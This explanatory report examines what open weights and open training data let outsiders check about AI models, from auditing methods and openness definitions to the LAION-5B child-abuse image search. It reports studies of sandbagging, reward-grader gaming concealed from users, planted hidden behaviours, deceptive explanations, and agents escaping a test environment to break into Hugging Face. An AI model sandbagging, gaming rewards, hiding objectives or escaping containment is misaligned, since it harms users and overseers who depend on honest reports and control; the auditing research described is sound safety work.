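# Transparency of open AI models as a basis for finding risks and building safeguards in public deployments

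## What can outsiders see when an AI model is "open"?

An open AI model is one whose developer publishes some or all of its parts, so that outsiders can download, run and study it. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a hosting company, and users reach it only through a service such as a chatbot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and many others have published models that anyone can download.

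A council, a hospital or a ministry can use either kind of model to handle its letters, records and enquiries. The case for an open model often rests on transparency. If anyone can examine the model, the argument goes, someone will find its faults, and the public body can then protect people against them. How far this holds depends on what the developer published, because "open" can mean anything from a single file of numbers to the full record of how the model was made.

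### The parts of a model

A language model is a long calculation. It turns a text into numbers, combines them with its own numbers, called weights, and produces a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. As the NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy, explains, the weights determine which output a given input produces. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them therefore has a working model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed just to load it at 405 gigabytes with one byte per weight, or 810 with two.

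To set the weights, the developer runs a program that shows the model one example after another and adjusts the weights slightly each time, so that the model's guesses move closer to the examples. These examples are the training data. For a large language model, they run to trillions of tokens, which are the words and pieces of words into which software splits text. The training code consists of the programs that filter the data and carry out the training, with all their settings. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It costs far less than training from scratch, and a user might do it to add a language missing from the original data or to teach a model the house style of a planning office.

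People often call any downloadable model "open source", a software term that misleads here in two ways. First, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases under that name leave out the training data or the full code, so the label overstates how much the developer has shared. Second, a programmer can read source code and work out what the program will do, but a file of weights contains billions of unlabelled numbers. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nothing in those numbers maps clearly onto the model's behaviour. Publishing the weights therefore lets outsiders run experiments on the model, but not read it as they would source code.

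### Levels of openness

Anyone can download the trained weights of an open-weight model, but often not its training data or training code. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation. Several other arrangements fall between these two or are less open than both. The table draws mainly on the levels that Zingg and colleagues describe, with examples current in 2026. Each row adds to the checks in the rows above it.

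| Level | What the developer makes available | What an outsider can check | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, answers only | A chat window or a programming interface | How the model answers chosen inputs; its scores on tests the outsider runs; signs that the provider has swapped one model for another | Claude, Gemini 3 |
| Closed model with fine-tuning | The same, plus a service for further training | How the answers change after training on the outsider's own examples | GPT-5 |
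| Open-weight model | The weights and the code to run them | The model's internal activity; what happens when someone alters the weights; whether a downloaded file matches the original | Llama 4, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 3 |
| Open weights with training code | Also the programs and settings for training | How the developer filtered the data and trained the model | ALIA (Spain) |
| Fully open model | Also the training data and documentation | What the data contain, such as test questions that the model saw in advance; parts of the training, by repeating them | OLMo, Pythia, Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) |

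Outsiders can't see everything even with the fully open models in the bottom row. Zingg and colleagues count a model as fully transparent if the developer publishes a large share of its data, and they include NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 although NVIDIA lacks the rights to redistribute some of the data it used. They also find that outsiders can't currently confirm in practice that a large model's published weights came from the published data, so users have to take the developer's word for it.

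In black-box testing, a tester sees only a model's answers to inputs. In white-box testing, the tester can also read or change the model's weights or internal activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) places a "gray-box" level between them, where the tester gets a partial view, such as the probabilities behind each word. Outsiders can do white-box work on a published model, but a developer can also grant such access privately. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) set out what closed developers could offer outside evaluators, up to full access to a model's internals. They found that evaluators usually get much less. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In principle, outsiders can examine a closed model as thoroughly as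 an open one, but publishing a model removes the developer's control over who examines it and for how long.

The table ranks models by what outsiders can see, but a licence can restrict use at any of the downloadable levels. The BigScience research project released its model BLOOM with weights, data and code, but the licence forbids certain uses. A researcher may hardly notice these restrictions, but a public body that wants to build a service on such a model has to read the terms.

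### Two definitions that part ways over training data

Two organisations have tried to define "open". The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, bases its Open Source AI Definition on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The definition requires developers to publish the weights and the complete code for training and running the system. Its requirement for training data is less strict. Developers must publish "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This means a complete description of all the data, plus a list of the data that others can obtain, free or for a fee, and where to find it.

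The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, backs a graded scheme. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, list 17 components of a release and sort them into three classes, each of which includes the one below:

- Class III, "Open Model", takes the model's design, the final weights, a technical report, test results, and two short documents known as a model card and a data card, which describe the model and its training data.
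- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training and testing and the data for the tests. An outsider can then rerun the developer's benchmarks, the standard tests behind its published scores.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets themselves, the code that prepared them, and snapshots of the weights from earlier in training.

Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records and publishes the weights, the code and a thorough description of the records, but not the records themselves. The model can count as open source AI under the Open Source Initiative's definition, but it cannot reach Class I because White and colleagues require the datasets. Conversely, a release that includes weights and documentation but not the training code can earn the Class III label "Open Model" but fails the Open Source Initiative's definition.

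The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends its choice not to require the release of all training data. The Initiative argues that privacy and copyright law often let a developer train on data that it may not pass on, so requiring every record would rule out open source in fields such as medicine. If one hospital can't release its data, a good description could still let another assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The Initiative also argues that training data are not equivalent to source code, since people who modify a finished model do not necessarily go back to the data. The answers are slightly stricter than the Initiative's definition, because they say that data the developer can legally reshare "must be shared". Critics reply that releasing anything less than the full data compromises transparency and security. Zingg and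 colleagues partly agree, and refuse to call such releases open data.

The Initiative has a fair point about people who want to modify a model, but people looking for risks lose more without the data itself. An outsider could learn from a description of the hospital's records that nearly all the patients came from one region, and suspect that the model will work badly for patients from elsewhere. The outsider would need the records themselves to find a batch of wrongly coded diagnoses or a patient's name that the model might repeat.

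The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) have since responded to the disagreement by giving each position its own name. Their non-binding *Vision on AI Openness* distinguishes "Open Source AI with Open Data" from "Open Source AI". The two lower categories are "Open Weights AI" and, for models with restrictive licences, "Weights Available AI". A developer may withhold data under the "Open Source AI" label only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible. The Open Source Initiative (2026), which helped to draft the text, describes that condition as narrower than its own.

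None of these labels comes with an independent inspection. Developers classify their own models under the Linux Foundation's scheme, though others can dispute the result, and the Open Source Initiative does not certify individual models. A public body that wants to know what it can check has to go through the list of published files.

### Inspecting a model, changing it, and controlling a copy

Open weights allow a deployer, the organisation that puts a model to use, to inspect the model or rely on others who have inspected it. The deployer can also modify the model by fine-tuning it or editing its weights. Finally, it can control its own copy by deciding where the model runs, who may use it, what records to keep, and when to move to a new version. This control comes from self-hosting, which means running a downloaded model on computers the deployer controls, whether owned or rented.

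An organisation can have full control of an open model without anyone having inspected how it performs on the organisation's task, but people arguing for open models tend to confuse control with inspection. Suppose a council downloads an open-weight model to summarise residents' letters about housing and runs it on a server with no internet connection. The letters never leave the building, and the model stays the same until the council replaces it, because no supplier can withdraw or alter it. But nobody, at the council or elsewhere, has tested the model on housing letters. If it tends to leave out a tenant's mention of asthma when summarising a complaint about damp, running it offline won't reveal the omission.

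A public body can also use a model that outsiders have inspected without controlling how it is run. University researchers may have studied an open-weight model for a year while a neighbouring council uses it through a commercial host. The council benefits from the inspection, but it sends its letters to another company's machines, and the host decides when to retire the model.

A fine-tuned model differs somewhat from the one that others examined. Özcan and colleagues report research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small changes that standard tests often failed to detect. A council that fine-tunes its model on ten years of correspondence can therefore rely only partly on earlier findings.

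All three benefits take resources to use. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, which makes a component available, from access, which takes hardware, skill and usable documentation. They estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B requires at least eight processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers, electricity and staff. Much smaller models run on a personal computer. Inspection also takes people, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science with contributors from more than 30 countries, states that publishing weights makes it more likely that someone will find a harmful flaw but does not guarantee it.

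### Risk from release and risk from use

Release risk is the risk to the world at large when a developer publishes a model's weights. A stranger can fine-tune away the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, then use the result for fraud or a cyberattack. Deployment risk comes from one organisation's use of a model for one purpose, as with the asthma detail lost from the housing letters. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a change of setting can alter a model's risks considerably even when its abilities stay the same. For example, a model that is harmless when drafting a newsletter may do damage when sorting emergency calls.

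Different people have control in the two cases. A city that self-hosts a model decides who may log in to its copy, can filter what goes in and comes out, and can switch it off. The developer can do none of this for any copy, and it cannot recall the files. The city cannot control release risk. Even if it secures its own copy perfectly, the fraudster still has another, and if it buys a closed model instead, the open one remains on the internet.

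Debates about whether developers should publish weights usually focus on marginal risk, the risk that an open release adds to what closed models and older technology such as search engines already make possible. This comparison keeps people from blaming open models for dangers that already existed, though the OECD's *AI openness* warns that measuring each release against an ever more permissive baseline can slowly raise the tolerance for harm. A city choosing software can conclude little from a low marginal risk, because marginal risk concerns what criminals gain from the release, not whether the model summarises a complaint correctly.

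The city's own work starts with risk identification, which Tse and colleagues define as finding, recognising and describing risks. The next step is to add safeguards, which are any measures in the model, the system around it or the work process that make a harm less likely or less severe. For the housing letters, the council could fine-tune the model to keep health details, or add software that flags medical words missing from a summary. It could also have a housing officer read the original letter before deciding anything, which would work just as well with a closed model.

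A common view is that open models suit public uses whose risks are known and well safeguarded, but not uses that are both high-risk and time-sensitive. A use is high-risk if an error can seriously harm someone's safety, rights or livelihood, and time-sensitive if people must act on the output before normal checking can finish. The first half of this view assumes that outsiders have found the risks that matter for the use, and that a public body can turn their findings into working safeguards. The reasoning behind the second half is less clear. Urgency reduces the time for checking closed models too, and an ambulance service whose network has failed may find a copy of an open model on its own machines more useful than published research.

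## What can testing the weights reveal, and what can it miss?

Outsiders can look for risks in a published model in several ways. The simplest methods require only a running copy of the model. Others involve examining its internal calculations as it runs, or training it further and observing what changes. Deeper access helps a great deal with some risks but barely helps with others.

### Putting thousands of questions to one copy

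Anyone can do black-box testing on a closed model, but a tester with a downloaded copy faces fewer restrictions. The copy stays the same from one test to the next, and no provider limits the number of questions or filters the answers. The tester can also write the opening words of a reply and let the model finish it, or drop the chat format and have the model continue plain text. With a closed model, the provider decides whether its service allows either.

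Such tests measure how often a given kind of input leads to a given kind of answer. The council that summarises housing letters could use them to find out whether the model leaves out illnesses, invents dates, or does worse with letters in broken English.

Faults like these show up in the output, so looking inside the model may add little. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested this for fairness in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into two classes. A second program then estimated the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. When the second program was large enough to use the extra answers, giving it up to 100 of the classifier's answers instead of 4 cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals cut the error by only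 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the classifier's answers, so they already contain the information an auditor needs.

In the 2026 paper *Computation, not weight access*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and four other GPT models audited small networks trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. The auditors did as well with a tool that returned only a network's predictions as with one that exposed its weights. When Astra had to read the weights without a calculation tool, it could recover a planted relationship from a network of 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion weights, more than 100 million times as many as the larger of those networks.

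### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose the council tests its model on 1,000 sample letters and finds no failures. The model may still fail sometimes. If it fails on one letter in 1,000 on average, it has a 37% chance of passing every test.

If the model's failure rate is p, it passes all 1,000 tests with probability (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least one test more than 95% of the time, so the council can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.3%. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of tests when all of them pass. If the service handles 200,000 letters a year, a 0.3% failure rate would still mean about 600 failures.

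| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in 200,000 queries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 5,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 |
| 600,000 | 0.0005% | 1 |

A council with its own copy pays no fee per question, which makes the tests in the lower rows more affordable, but someone still has to mark the answers. If the markers miss half of the failures, the limit after 1,000 clean tests doubles to 0.6%, or 1,200 letters.

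The calculation also assumes that the test letters are a random sample of the letters the service will receive. Test letters made up by council staff may all be clear and complete. Suppose 5% of residents write through translation software and none of the test letters look like theirs. The model could fail on all 10,000 letters those residents send each year, and the tests would not detect it. A thousand rewordings of ten letters may also give the council little more evidence than ten tests would, and ten tests without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 26%.

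Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, likewise argue that adding more prompts to a bias test does not guarantee that it represents the property the auditor cares about. They also warn that vendors tend to train models to do well on the tests they expect. They advise starting from the intended use, meaning what the model should and should not do, where people will use it, and whom it affects. The council could do this by drawing test letters at random from its own archive and asking housing officers to mark the summaries.

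### Repeating somebody else's tests

When a model is public, others can rerun a test to see whether the result holds. This can expose a developer's inflated score or a researcher's mistake. Tse and colleagues list such checks on developers' claims among the benefits of open weights. They add that testing is more realistic because testers can attack the model with the same public tools a real attacker would use.

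The weights alone may not be enough to repeat a test properly. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) tests models that approximate the calculations behind running a power grid, checking whether their answers stay the same when the same grid is described in different but equivalent ways. Two of the models, GridSFM-Open and LUMINA-2M, came with both their weights and the exact steps for preparing the data, including the order of the columns. The auditors could therefore compare a trained model with an untrained one of the same design to see whether training had reduced or increased the inconsistencies. Without those steps, an auditor could not have been sure whether an error came from the model or from a misplaced column.

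The same paper suggests that developers of closed models could run the public tests themselves and publish signed results in a shared format. Readers would then have to trust that the results came from the model. Goyal's team simulated a developer who sometimes answers a query with the model's response to a different one. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Detectors given only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5 however much data they had. Access to the model's raw scores and internal layers added about 0.2 on average. A tester who runs the weights avoids this problem because the answers come straight from the model.

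### Reading and changing the activity inside

Once a model is trained, its weights stay fixed, but the numbers its layers compute, called activations, vary with the text it processes. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations to recognise one thing, such as a false statement. The probe measures how closely a new reply's activations resemble those from labelled examples, so it can flag a reply even when the text looks normal.

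Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies in four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In the training examples, a reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise got right. Access to a single layer made a large difference. The probes scored 0.92 with that layer and 100 examples, compared with 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no internal layers. With both the layer and 3,000 examples, they scored 0.98. For most of the models, further layers added almost nothing.

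The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as denying knowledge of a subject to a user who had announced a harmful purpose. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, which means that a probe given one lie and one honest reply picks out the lie about two times in three. On one kind of lie, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. On average, more training examples made the scores on unfamiliar lies slightly worse. A high published score is therefore weak evidence that a probe will catch a different fault, whether it is used for testing or for live monitoring.

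Researchers can also change the activations and see what happens to the answer. Cyberey's team used this to look for bias in open-weight models on four simulated tasks: scoring loan applicants, deciding court cases, admitting students and answering medical exam questions. To test for gender bias in credit scoring, they took these steps:

1. They collected sentences that suggest a man or a woman to varying degrees, and worked out the direction in the model's activations that separates the two. This direction is called a steering vector.
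2. They removed the applicant's stated gender from each loan profile and cancelled any gender signal that remained along that direction.
3. They pushed the activations along the direction in small steps, from the masculine end to the feminine end, and recorded the model's prediction at each step.
4. They fitted a straight line to the predictions. Its slope measures how strongly the prediction depends on gender, and for a fair credit model it should be close to zero.

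When the researchers swapped "male" and "female" in the profiles, Llama 3.1 8B's predictions differed by less than 1%. Steering gave a sensitivity of 5%, with men more likely to get a bad credit rating. The gap between the two methods was larger in the court task, where the only evidence was a sentence spoken by the defendant in either African American or mainstream white English. For Saul-7B, a model built for legal text, conviction rates differed by about 2.5% in the ordinary test and 20% with steering, both to the disadvantage of Black defendants.

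These larger numbers are not an exact measure of bias, because they depend on the texts used to make the steering vector. With a vector taken from a different set of texts, Saul-7B's score dropped from about 20 to 5, though the bias was still in the same direction. The ordinary test was even less stable. When the researchers stated the defendant's race outright instead of implying it through dialect, the apparent bias went from 3 points against Black defendants to 15 points in their favour. Steering does not find large biases everywhere, since both methods mostly found little bias on admissions and medical questions. Cyberey and colleagues also found that ordinary tests moved closer to the steering results when the texts contained strong indirect hints of gender. A housing department could use steering to find out that its tests need more indirect hints, and then measure the effect on its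 own cases.

Internal access can also mislead an auditor. *How to train your model organism* (2026) had an AI auditor look for biases that researchers had planted in clinical models. All three white-box tools helped when the bias concerned race, but steering lowered the auditor's recovery score by 0.21 when it concerned age.

### Splitting activity into features

Auditors can build a probe only for a risk they have already thought of, but a sparse autoencoder can point them to others. It is a second network that represents the activations at one layer as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a very large set. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to building regulations and another to flattery. If a feature for nationality kept appearing while the model summarised complaints about damp, an auditor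 would know to use ordinary tests next to check whether nationality affects the summaries.

A feature's label may be wrong, so *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) treats labels as hypotheses until someone has checked them on fresh texts and altered the feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Its method looks for features that a model has and a reference group of models lacks, so it can miss a fault that every model in the group shares.

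### Training the model further to see what emerges

Fine-tuning can test a model as well as adapt it. It measures how easily the model's behaviour changes, and it can reveal the accidental loss of safety training that Özcan and colleagues described. It can also bring out harmful abilities that the model did not show in earlier tests, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Some closed providers also sell fine-tuning, but they choose the method and can reject training data.

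*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with the others in a contest led by the UK's AI Security Institute. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which sandbagged, meaning that they performed below their real ability in tests. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers. After 160 person-hours of questioning the models and reading their activations, it classified only one of the five correctly and mistook all three normal models for sandbaggers. Its probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also gave false alarms, and the team could not tell which warnings were correct.

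The team then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could train the models. Training on one correct worked example from the test was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance. The same training sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at showing which models had been doing it. That may be enough for a public body, which can train its copy on a few examples of its own task without first finding out whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that real sandbagging might be harder to remove than the kind they planted, and that results from one team and a few models cannot establish a general success rate.

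### Searching for a hidden objective

In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes an experiment at Anthropic in which auditors examined a model without knowing what they were looking for. The researchers had trained the model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in its training, even when this made its answers worse for users. For example, the model learned from invented documents that the grader gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The researchers also trained the model not to disclose this behaviour.

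Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been made. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts that brought out the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it did not find the objective.

Advocates of open models often cite this result, but it only partly supports their case. The model was closed and Anthropic gave the teams access privately, so the experiment measures the value of access, not of public release. The successful teams also had the training data, which most open-weight releases leave out, so the result doesn't show how they would have done with the weights alone.

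In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on models that anyone can download. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and counted as a success if any of them was right.

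With an ordinary chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI model to write a wide variety of text openings for the target to continue. The next two tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, made the target write the user's side of the conversation or finish a reply that the tool had begun. All three count as black-box methods because they do not look inside the model. However, they need a level of control over the model that a chat window does not give but anyone with the weights has.

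White-box tools gave a smaller and less consistent benefit. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on the hardest, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. The agent noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 of 16 after a sparse autoencoder turned up features about AI governance and criticism of government, while two of the black-box tools each reached 15 of 16. In another case, the features pointed quite clearly to programming tests, where the fault lay, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A skilled human auditor might have done better with the same clue.

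These success rates will not apply exactly to real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops over the whole of training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises the same doubt about this type of experiment in general, because results vary with how researchers plant the behaviour. Some planted behaviours can escape every current inspection method, so a clean audit makes a hidden fault less likely but cannot rule one out.

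### Why readable weights do not explain a decision

Suppose the council's model gives a housing application low priority, and the applicant asks which facts in her file made the difference and whether a different fact would have changed the outcome. With the weights and the application, an engineer can recalculate every step that led to the result. But the steps, like the weights, are unlabelled numbers, so they don't directly answer her questions.

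The council could ask the model for its reasons, but a model can give a fluent reason unrelated to how it reached the answer. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested in *Pando* whether white-box tools do better. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small open-weight model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by secret rules. Each case listed ten facts, and the rule used one to four of them. A third of the models learned to state their true rule, a third learned to state a false one, and a third learned no explanation. An AI auditor saw ten decisions from each model and had to predict the rest.

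For the models with no explanation, the auditor was right 75.0% of the time without any tools. The best white-box method, which estimates how much each fact pushes the decision and in which direction, raised this to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders and methods that trace circuits inside the model gave no reliable benefit. When a model stated its true rule, an auditor who read the explanation reached 81.8%, better than with any white-box tool. When the stated rule was false, the auditor did worse with the explanation (73.1%) than without it. In practice, an auditor doesn't know in advance whether the explanation is true.

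Zhong and colleagues also found that most of the tools failed because they mainly detected which facts appeared in the text, and hardly detected which ones the decision depended on. A housing application mentions income whether or not the model uses it, so finding a feature for income is only weak evidence that the decision depends on income. When a rule used four facts, every method, including the best, was right only about 57% to 61% of the time, not far above a coin toss. These models were small and their rules were simple, so a model that weighs a ten-page file would probably be harder to explain.

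The council can give the applicant a more useful answer by changing one fact at a time and rerunning the application. If her priority rises when her income changes but stays the same when her address does, she learns which of these changes affects the result in her own case. This is a black-box test, but an archived copy of the weights ensures that the council runs it on the same model that made the original decision.

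### Vetted access to closed models

Marks and his colleagues ran their audit on a closed model, so it is fair to object that nobody needs to publish weights. A developer could give access only to trusted experts, who could see more than the public sees of an open-weight model. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. It explained that some safety-relevant information, such as details of training, was too commercially sensitive or too useful to malicious actors to share with the public. People who download a model's weights don't get this information.

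Vetted access can allow deeper testing than open weights, but only if the developer grants it. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators usually get much less than full access. Access was still limited after a serious incident in 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

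Independence is harder to secure, because the developer chooses its examiners. In an open letter in September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, asked for the same access as the developer's own assessors, direct contact with the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed.

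Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried about trade secrets. Proposed precautions included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Two days after that report, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

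Researchers who work on open weights need no such agreement. They can start when they like, publish what they find, and invite a rival to repeat the work on the same weights, but no one is required to do this research.

Vetted evaluators and public bodies also tend to want different things. Anthropic's arrangement with METR concerns the risks of building very powerful models. A university team in Virginia decided to look for racial bias in court decisions, and it could do so on models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba without asking those companies. A housing department that wants to know whether a model's priorities depend on a tenant's ethnicity could commission a similar study of an open-weight model. With a closed model, it could still run thousands of black-box tests using names, dialects and other indirect hints, which would be enough for many purposes. To look for the dependence inside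 the model, it would have to persuade the developer to give someone access to the model's internals.

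## What do open training data and training records add?

Training produces a model's weights, but the weights contain no list of the texts used. Suppose the council finds that its model summarises letters from tenants on benefits more curtly than other letters. Tests on the weights may show how strongly the model reacts to the mention of benefits, but they can't show whether the difference comes from newspaper columns, online comments or a few hundred badly marked examples near the end of training. To find that out, someone has to examine the training data and the records of how the developer collected, filtered and used it.

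Tse and colleagues describe the benefits of open weights but acknowledge that nobody can reproduce a model's training without the data and code, which most open-weight releases leave out.

### What the weights leave unanswered

Developers advertise their models with benchmark scores, but many benchmark questions are on the web with their answers. A model trained on them may be repeating an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model scores 80% on a 1,000-question test of housing law. If 200 of the questions were in its training data and it got all of those right, it answered only 600 of the other 800 correctly, or 75%. Anyone with the training data can search for the questions and make this correction. With only the weights, a tester can look for signs of memorisation, such as the model completing a question from its first few words, but can't count how many of the questions were in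 the training data.

People can sometimes use the same method to find out whether a developer used their writing or personal details. If a model continues a long, unusual passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in the training data. If it doesn't, the author has learned very little, because models train on far more text than they can recite.

It is also hard to tell from a model's weights what the developer left out of the training data. A model may fail to answer a question because it never learned the facts or because it was trained to refuse. Further training can help distinguish the two, since a model that was trained to refuse usually recovers its knowledge quickly. But this doesn't show what else the developer's filter removed. A filter that drops pages with sexual vocabulary might also drop advice on contraception, and a health service would want to know that before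 putting the model on its website.

Snapshots of the weights from earlier in training help researchers trace where a behavior came from. If the curt summaries first appear between two snapshots, and the developer recorded the order of the data, researchers can focus on the texts the model was trained on between those snapshots.

### A search through 5.8 billion images

In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a public dataset of about 5.8 billion entries for training image generators. Each entry had a link to an image on the web, a caption and some figures calculated from the image, including an estimate of how likely it was to be unsafe for work. LAION did not distribute the images, so anyone training a model had to download them from the links. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator with open weights, trained it partly on this dataset.

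People in the field had said that they had come across child sexual abuse material in the data, but nobody had measured how much there was. The law also forbids most people to go looking for such images. In September 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, began a search in which the researchers never viewed the images. He described the method to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

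1. The researchers picked out the entries that the dataset's own figures rated most likely to be unsafe. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with the fingerprints of known abuse images.
2. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who are allowed to view such material, checked the matches.
3. The researchers then looked for entries similar to the confirmed ones, using the numbers that represent each image's content. This gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA.
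4. To find abuse images that nobody had catalogued, they ran candidates through a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Canadian centre.
5. They compared the exact fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

Thiel (2023) published the results that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. The search found 3,226 suspected items, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

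The confirmed items made up about one entry in 5.8 million. Someone who checked a million entries at random would have had an 84% chance of finding none. Thiel's team found them because it could use figures supplied with the dataset to decide where to look.

### Withdrawal and reissue

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before the report was officially published. LAION (2024) complained that it had heard of the findings only a day earlier, from the press, although the researchers had known of the problem for weeks or months.

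Thiel pointed out to Hendrix that if LAION deleted only the bad links from the dataset and published a new version, anyone could compare the two versions and obtain a list of links to abuse images. LAION therefore also deleted tens of millions of other entries, to hide the dangerous links among harmless ones. It found the dangerous links without opening any image, by matching the fingerprints in its dataset against more than 16 million from child protection organisations.

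This turned up 2,236 suspect links, including Thiel's 1,008. On 30 August 2024 LAION released Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion entries, in two versions. One excludes the entries that look most suspicious, and the other also excludes most pornography. Researchers have to state their affiliation and agree to conditions to download either version.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, while Thiel guessed that the true number might be two to five times what his team had found. LAION's limit covers only images that its partner organisations already knew of by July 2024, and its exact fingerprints miss pictures that have been resized or cropped. Thiel's guess allows for unknown images and for dead links, which made up about 30% of the links his team checked. Nobody can now retrieve everything the models were trained on, so a list of links is a weaker record than a stored copy of the data, though storing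 a copy would have meant possessing the illegal images.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends that anyone assembling an image dataset first check the images against the fingerprints of known abuse images. Thiel thought LAION could have caught every catalogued image this way while building its dataset. Cleaning the dataset afterwards did not change the models that developers had already trained on it, and when he spoke to Hendrix, Thiel knew of no platform that had removed such a model.

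### Why a secret dataset would have escaped the search

Every stage of Thiel's search used links, safety estimates, content figures or fingerprints that LAION had published. The developer of a closed model could run the same search on its own data, and a careful one would, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's account of the result.

Testing the finished model couldn't have shown whether its training data contained abuse images either. An image generator that has learned about children and about adult pornography can combine the two, so it can produce abusive images without having been trained on any. A company that hosts its own model can also block such requests, so users would see nothing wrong even if the data did contain abuse images. The scandal fell on the organisation that had let people inspect its data, though Thiel suspected that other generators had the same problem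 to varying degrees. He had expected readers to treat his findings as an argument against open models, and replied that he could do the analysis only because the developers had been transparent about their training material.

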